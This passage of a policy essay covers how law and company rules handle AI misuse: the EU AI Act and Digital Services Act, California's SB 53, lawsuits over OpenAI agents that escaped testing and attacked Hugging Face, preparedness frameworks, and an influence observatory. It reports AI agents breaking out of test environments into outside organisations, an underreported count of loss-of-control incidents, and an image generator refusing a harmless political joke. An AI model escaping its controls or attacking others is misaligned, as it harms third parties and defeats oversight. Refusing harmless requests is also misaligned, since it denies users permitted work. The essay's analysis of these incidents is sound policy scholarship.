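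- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train employees to recognise phishing and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- *Remedy* reduces the damage after a success. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

A society chooses among such measures by continually repeating three steps. It identifies and assesses the risks, looks for possible responses, then puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work. It uses the results in the next round. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience.

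Sometimes a single round takes little time or money. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on public health insurance. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly in response, the US government's portal for comments on federal rules later added tests to check that users are human. Today's AI agents may well get past such tests, in which case officials will need another round.

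### Whether adaptation can keep up

An attacker can download a new model within hours, while a hospital may need a budget, a supplier and a year to strengthen its defences. Bernardi and colleagues admit that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

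The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan generally expect AI to change society slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that attackers are an exception, because attackers can do harm without the slow organisational change that most uses of AI require. They still favour resilience, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If restrictions are the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could make them all ineffective at once.

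They point to cybersecurity, where automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and security improved. In the early years, though, fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites. A school or small hospital with nobody to run such tools could be similarly vulnerable now.

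Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences to centre on resilience, with work on the models themselves as only one part. In the same essay they announce a new research organisation that will study such questions, which gives them a stake in the claim. An estimate of how much AI spending goes to resilience would be a fairer test of neglect, similar to the OECD's estimate that 27% of climate finance went to adaptation.

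Their explanation for the neglect is plausible in any case. A president can restrict a few companies with a single order, but protecting thousands of schools and hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

A delay of a few months is still useful if defenders use it to prepare. If hospitals need 24 months to prepare for a new kind of attack and attackers can get the necessary model immediately, the hospitals are exposed for two years. Restrictions that hold for six months cut that to 18 months, provided the hospitals start preparing at once. If everyone treats the restrictions as the solution and waits, the hospitals are still exposed for two years, starting six months later. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to allow time for this preparation.

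### The case for open models

The duty to prevent misuse is hardest to reconcile with open-weight models, because a developer that must supervise its users can't let them run the model privately. Open release encourages innovation, lets outside researchers examine the model, and keeps a few companies from dominating the market and deciding what everyone else may do with AI. Bernardi and colleagues list these benefits alongside serious harms, such as sexual images of children, and hope that adaptation will let society keep more of the benefits.

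Defenders of free expression worry about who decides what counts as misuse. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. No law required the refusal, and the picture would have been an ordinary, harmless joke about a politician. Users can't vote AI companies out, and when only a few companies offer good models, their rules can restrict speech almost as effectively as a law.

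Liability can make providers even stricter. Suppose a type of request is worth a dollar to each user and earns the provider one cent, while the expected damage is two cents per request. If the provider has to pay for the damage and can't raise its price, it will refuse every such request, and users will lose a dollar each time to prevent two cents of expected damage. Because the provider bears the cost of misuse but gets very little of the benefit from honest use, a duty to prevent all foreseeable misuse would lead to far too many refusals.

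Governments can also abuse control over models. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that enforcing limits on capable models would eventually require licences and restrictions on open weights, which would give officials power over what people may research and publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

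This history gives good reason to distrust broad controls, but it doesn't prove that every release is safe. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that finds software flaws also helps its users attack others. For most of the misuse described so far, including phishing and propaganda, the maker of an open-weight model could meet a reasonable duty by testing the model before release, removing dangerous capabilities that have little legitimate use, and not promoting it to criminals. Holding the maker responsible for what every later user does would amount to banning open models. The case for withholding a model is much stronger when it could help someone cause mass casualties and there is no workable defence.

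American legislators faced a similar choice in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by distributing the instructions.

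## Laws and company rules for what a system makes possible

Senator Feinstein's proposal regulated a kind of content in its first draft but an act by the time it passed. Newer laws also regulate a platform's overall effects, or the capability of a model before anyone has misused it.

### One fake-news network under four kinds of rule

Suppose a French agency runs a network much like LKM's. It uses a commercial AI model to write articles for 70 sites that pose as independent newsrooms, and 250 fake accounts promote the articles on a large social media platform. Before a presidential election, a client pays the agency to attack a candidate.

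| What the rule regulates | Example | Whom it reaches | What an enforcer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | France's 2018 law against the manipulation of information | Platforms and website hosts | A misleading claim is spreading artificially and could distort the vote |
| A user's act | France's electoral code | The agency, perhaps its client | Someone used false news to divert votes |
| A platform's overall effects | The EU's Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform failed to assess or reduce the risk of manipulation |
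| A model's capability | The EU's AI Act | The model's provider | The provider failed to assess or reduce the risks of a very capable model |

In the three months before a national election, France's 2018 law gives a judge 48 hours to decide whether to stop a false claim from spreading. The claim must be spreading deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, so this content rule includes a test of scale. But the judge still has to consider particular claims, which may be impractical for a network like LKM's, which published 8,913 articles.

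The electoral code sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for using false news to divert votes. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that false news changed any votes, since even researchers with thousands of paid participants find that effect hard to measure.

The AI Act also has a labeling rule for AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must label the text as AI-generated unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The agency could meet that condition for its fake newsrooms by having an employee read each article.

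### What platforms must assess

The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess the systemic risks of its service, including any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections and civic debate. It must consider deliberate manipulation through fake accounts and automation, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. It must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine violators up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

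Under this law, the agency's 250 accounts count as one problem even if every post is lawful, so it comes closer to measuring aggregate harm than the other three rules in the table. The Commission used it this way in December 2024, shortly after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. It opened proceedings against TikTok over suspected failures to limit manipulation around the election.

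But each platform assesses only its own service. These assessments don't cover the 70 websites, and a fake newsroom with a few thousand readers is far too small to be required to do one. The law also can't make effects on opinion easier to measure. A platform can count the fake accounts it removed and the views their posts received without knowing whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

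The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can do many different tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance through products that other companies build on the model.

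The second half of this definition describes aggregate harm quite well, but the first half ties it to very capable models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the Commission can also designate others. Researchers usually estimate the operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

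6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. In the persuasion experiments, extra training made a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore do a lot with a model whose maker would normally owe no assessment of systemic risk.

Providers above the threshold must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

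The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. Two of them cover most of the misuse described so far:

- *Cyber offence* is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. It includes making attacks much easier for people with little skill and helping attackers to find flaws or attack more targets.
- *Harmful manipulation* is the risk that a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The Code is particularly concerned with long conversations in which people can't tell that someone is trying to influence them.

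(The other two are weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.) Signatories mostly assess these risks by testing what a model can do, but the Code also asks them to monitor what happens after release. A provider that followed the Code well would have a reason to notice that one customer was writing for 70 newsrooms. A model might pass every test before release and still write those newsrooms' articles, because fluent news copy requires no unusual ability to manipulate.

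The Act also bans some uses of AI directly, including deceiving people in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to the agency itself, but a regulator would need to show that the articles impaired readers' ability to make an informed decision, which is nearly as hard as proving that votes changed.

### The Commission's first cases

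Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The first cases handled by the European Commission's AI Office concern accidents in testing. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could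 begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the fair question of whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an escape.

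However, the Act tells providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems strong if the company later sells the model, because it must then produce an assessment and could hardly omit that the model had attacked other organisations. The argument is much weaker for an experimental version that is never sold.

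A ruling on escaped agents wouldn't settle what a provider must do when a customer misuses its model. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office's requests also covered outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". A Commission standard on monitoring would help far more against the French network than any ruling about test environments.

### American measures, binding and voluntary

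The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it reach deliberate misuse? | What does it measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only the most severe kinds | Capability, and very serious incidents |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Only if the court issues orders | No, it concerns accidents in testing | Danger to the public from many incidents |
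| June 2026 executive order | No | Indirectly, if tests cover what attackers could do | Models before release |
| June 2026 export-control action | Yes, while it lasted | Only by removing models from everyone | No effects of actual use |
| September 2026 accord | No | Depends on standards still to come | Companies' internal controls |
| Three bills in Congress | No, none has passed | Mainly by blocking dangerous models | Mainly capability |

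### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

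The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
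- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fake-news network fits none of these, however many people it deceives. The law also leaves out most of the cyberattacks described earlier. GTG-1002's operators approved the important steps, so the attack had meaningful human oversight. A system like exploit_agent might meet the definition's requirement that such oversight be absent, but nothing known about its attacks suggests damage near $1 billion.

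The words "a single incident" exclude much aggregate harm. Suppose an automated system breaks into 10,000 businesses separately and costs each of them $200,000. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each break-in falls far below it. If the system instead breaks into one supplier and causes the same losses to the same businesses, the damage clearly comes from one incident. A court might also treat the 10,000 separate break-ins as a single incident, but the law gives no rule for counting incidents.

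SB 53 is stricter than several company policies in one respect. It excludes risk from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a competitor's model would have given the same answer. If existing models counted as part of the baseline, the baseline would shift with each release, and each new model could seem almost harmless.

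Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of these reports. The summaries will measure harm across companies, but will probably cover very few cases, because most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

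*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the attack on Hugging Face triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and in August asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would fill an obvious gap, but it concerns what models do inside a developer's own tests, so it would not help the law reach a customer who runs an extortion campaign.

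### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws. One prohibits unfair and misleading business practices, and the other covers public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares.

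Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment that had too little oversight and known kinds of weakness. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) presents the alleged obstruction of Bonta's investigation as a main part of the case. No court has yet tested these allegations. After the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

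The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted every customer whom a false statement about safety had misled, the total could be enormous. Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the smaller sum.

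The nuisance claim is relevant to aggregate harm because it concerns the condition of the public as a whole. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Thousands of organisations might each spend a little on extra security because of a danger that none of them created. One could make a similar argument about a provider that tolerates widespread misuse, but that provider could reply that its customers chose to do the harm. OpenAI could not give that reply here because no customer carried out the attack.

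Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had already prepared a broader case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair business practices and ask for court orders. Their examples include an agent that entered an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general does not. The groups' case is also about agents acting without human direction, so neither suit would establish what a provider owes for deliberate misuse.

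### Washington's orders, accord and bills

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement, expressly not a licence, under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. That month, however, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice.

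An early look at a model could reveal that it is unusually good at breaking into computers, but not how many people will use it for that or how much their attacks will cost. Withdrawing a model in response to misuse also takes it away from defenders, such as a hospital's security team, as well as extortionists. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the government makes this trade-off well. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials won't disclose how the arrangement works.

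The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is also voluntary. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. The accord could help against deliberate misuse if the standards covered how quickly a company finds coordinated accounts, or how many wrongful bans it reverses.

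Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
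- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would suit the Hugging Face attack well. It would help less against ShinyHunters, whose agents did roughly what the criminals wanted. Evaluators inside a company could be more useful in that case, if the law let them examine patterns of use as well as unreleased models. Approval before release can prevent misuse only if regulators predict it, and the French network probably wouldn't need any model capability that a regulator would block.

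### China's rules

China regulates AI misuse mainly through content rules and registration. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, forbid providers and users from using AI to make or spread fake news, and require providers to verify users' identities. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file, and platforms have had to check for them. The 2023 generative AI rules require public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

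This last test considers a service's possible influence on society, which in principle is a closer measure of aggregate harm than the number of computing operations. But officials decide what is fake and which kinds of mobilisation are dangerous, so the same rules also serve censorship. The rules offer little protection to people abroad, because those on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, and the operators who attacked Sanae Takaichi and Chinese dissidents appear to have been working for the authorities.

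### Persuasion and hacking in company frameworks

Companies also write their own rules about which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from 2023, graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, although its recent models had already reached the medium risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company wanted a sharper focus on the risks that mattered most. The company would address political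 manipulation through its usage rules and other safeguards.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the removal of the persuasion category the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He thought other companies should have copied OpenAI's original category.

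Because OpenAI doesn't track persuasion as a risk category, no test result obliges it to strengthen its safeguards if a future model turns out to be far more persuasive than today's. The choice has some merit. Most influence operations fail for lack of an audience, and a test before release can't measure an audience that doesn't exist yet. Usage rules and account investigations can also catch an operator whose model is only averagely persuasive. But a company can use these measures and also test its models.

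Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction that September by adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that it covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. To measure this, Google DeepMind (2026) records participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns each person to material without AI, a model told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. Researchers then measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour also changed. The company still described the threshold as exploratory in March 2026.

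Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the threshold and lists it under misuse, together with cyber capability and weapons. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this version an improvement overall but found that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Google DeepMind's experiments measure how much a model moves a person who is already paying attention. Suppose one model moves 1,000 people by 10 points each, and another moves a million people by 2 points each. The second has 200 times the total effect, but the first looks five times as dangerous in the laboratory. A developer can estimate the reach of its own chatbot, but it has little idea how many people a customer's fake accounts will reach.

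Both companies track hacking ability, and OpenAI has had to act on it because of its recent models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach the critical level. If suitably equipped, Astra can find new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began rewriting the rules because of hacking ability and the escaped agents, and persuasion apparently played no part.

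OpenAI's critical level describes attacks on strong defences, but cheap attacks on weak ones could do more damage in total. The next level down, called high, fits these attacks better because it includes models that remove bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a larger scale. But both levels describe what a model can do, so a company could stay within its framework while thousands of customers used a less capable model for small thefts. Only the company's monitoring and bans could then stop them.

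### A shared observatory

In their *Science* article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory to monitor the swarms' effects. Platforms and model providers would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and research groups would add their own reports. It would quickly publish warnings that rank each incident by how certain the source is and by the likely harm to civic life. It would also keep a public database so that researchers could compare which responses worked in different countries.

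The observatory would work well for a case like the French network, where the model's provider sees one customer writing for 70 newsrooms and the platform sees 250 accounts that promote them. Today the two companies share what they know only when one of them decides to send a tip. A common database would also include unremarkable failures, which providers now have little reason to publish, and so would show more accurately how often influence operations succeed.

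Anonymised signals are hard to combine, however. To connect the provider's customer with the platform's accounts, the observatory needs something that appears in both sets of records. Fingerprints of the published articles might work, since they identify a text without naming its author. They would fail when a swarm rewrites every message, which is the case that worries Schroeder and colleagues.

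Ranking incidents by likely civic harm would be harder still. The observatory could count views and news reports, much as the Breakout Scale does, but researchers don't yet know how much a fake crowd changes opinions. A confident ranking might also bring a small operation more attention than it got on its own. Schroeder and colleagues themselves warn that some threat actors may welcome exposure because it makes people distrust everything they read.

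The observatory's governing board would include rotating delegates from member states, alongside technologists and civil society groups. Some of those states run influence operations or pay firms to run them, so their delegates would have a reason to delay warnings about their own governments. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes a "distributed" observatory instead. One government would find it harder to block several independent centres that publish separately, but a platform could ignore them more easily than it could ignore the United Nations.

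The swarm article also recommends standard tests of how persuasive a model is, with the scores published before release. This would restore roughly what OpenAI dropped and apply it to every leading developer. Its other main proposals would have platforms run permanent detectors for unlikely coordination, with public audits, and rehearse against simulated swarms before elections. Users could install optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts. Simulations can test whether a detector finds the fake accounts its designers imagined, but measuring how much harm it misses requires data from real campaigns.

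### The market for fake engagement

Schroeder and colleagues would also regulate the companies that sell fake followers, views and whole influence campaigns. The Max Planck Society's summary adds limits on earning money from fake engagement. These measures would apply however the seller produced the accounts, so they would work even against someone running an open-weight model privately.

A 2024 rule from the US Federal Trade Commission already bans buying or selling fake followers or views that come from bots or hijacked accounts, if the parties know or should know they are fake. But the rule covers only misrepresentation for a commercial purpose, so a campaign that buys followers to make a candidate look popular might not break it. Extending the rule to political influence would cover such cases, though the law would need to protect people who post anonymously for good reasons.

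Such limits work mainly by making fake accounts more expensive. Suppose enforcement raises the price of an account from 10 cents to $2. An operator with 250 accounts would pay $500 instead of $25, a small expense on a budget of $600,000 a year, the amount requested in the Rybar user's most ambitious pitch. An operator with 10,000 accounts would pay $20,000 instead of $1,000. If platforms also found and removed all 10,000 every month, replacing them would cost $240,000 a year, or 40% of that budget. The limits would therefore be most effective against large swarms, provided that operators have to buy their accounts, though the Malaysian platform managed about a thousand of its own.
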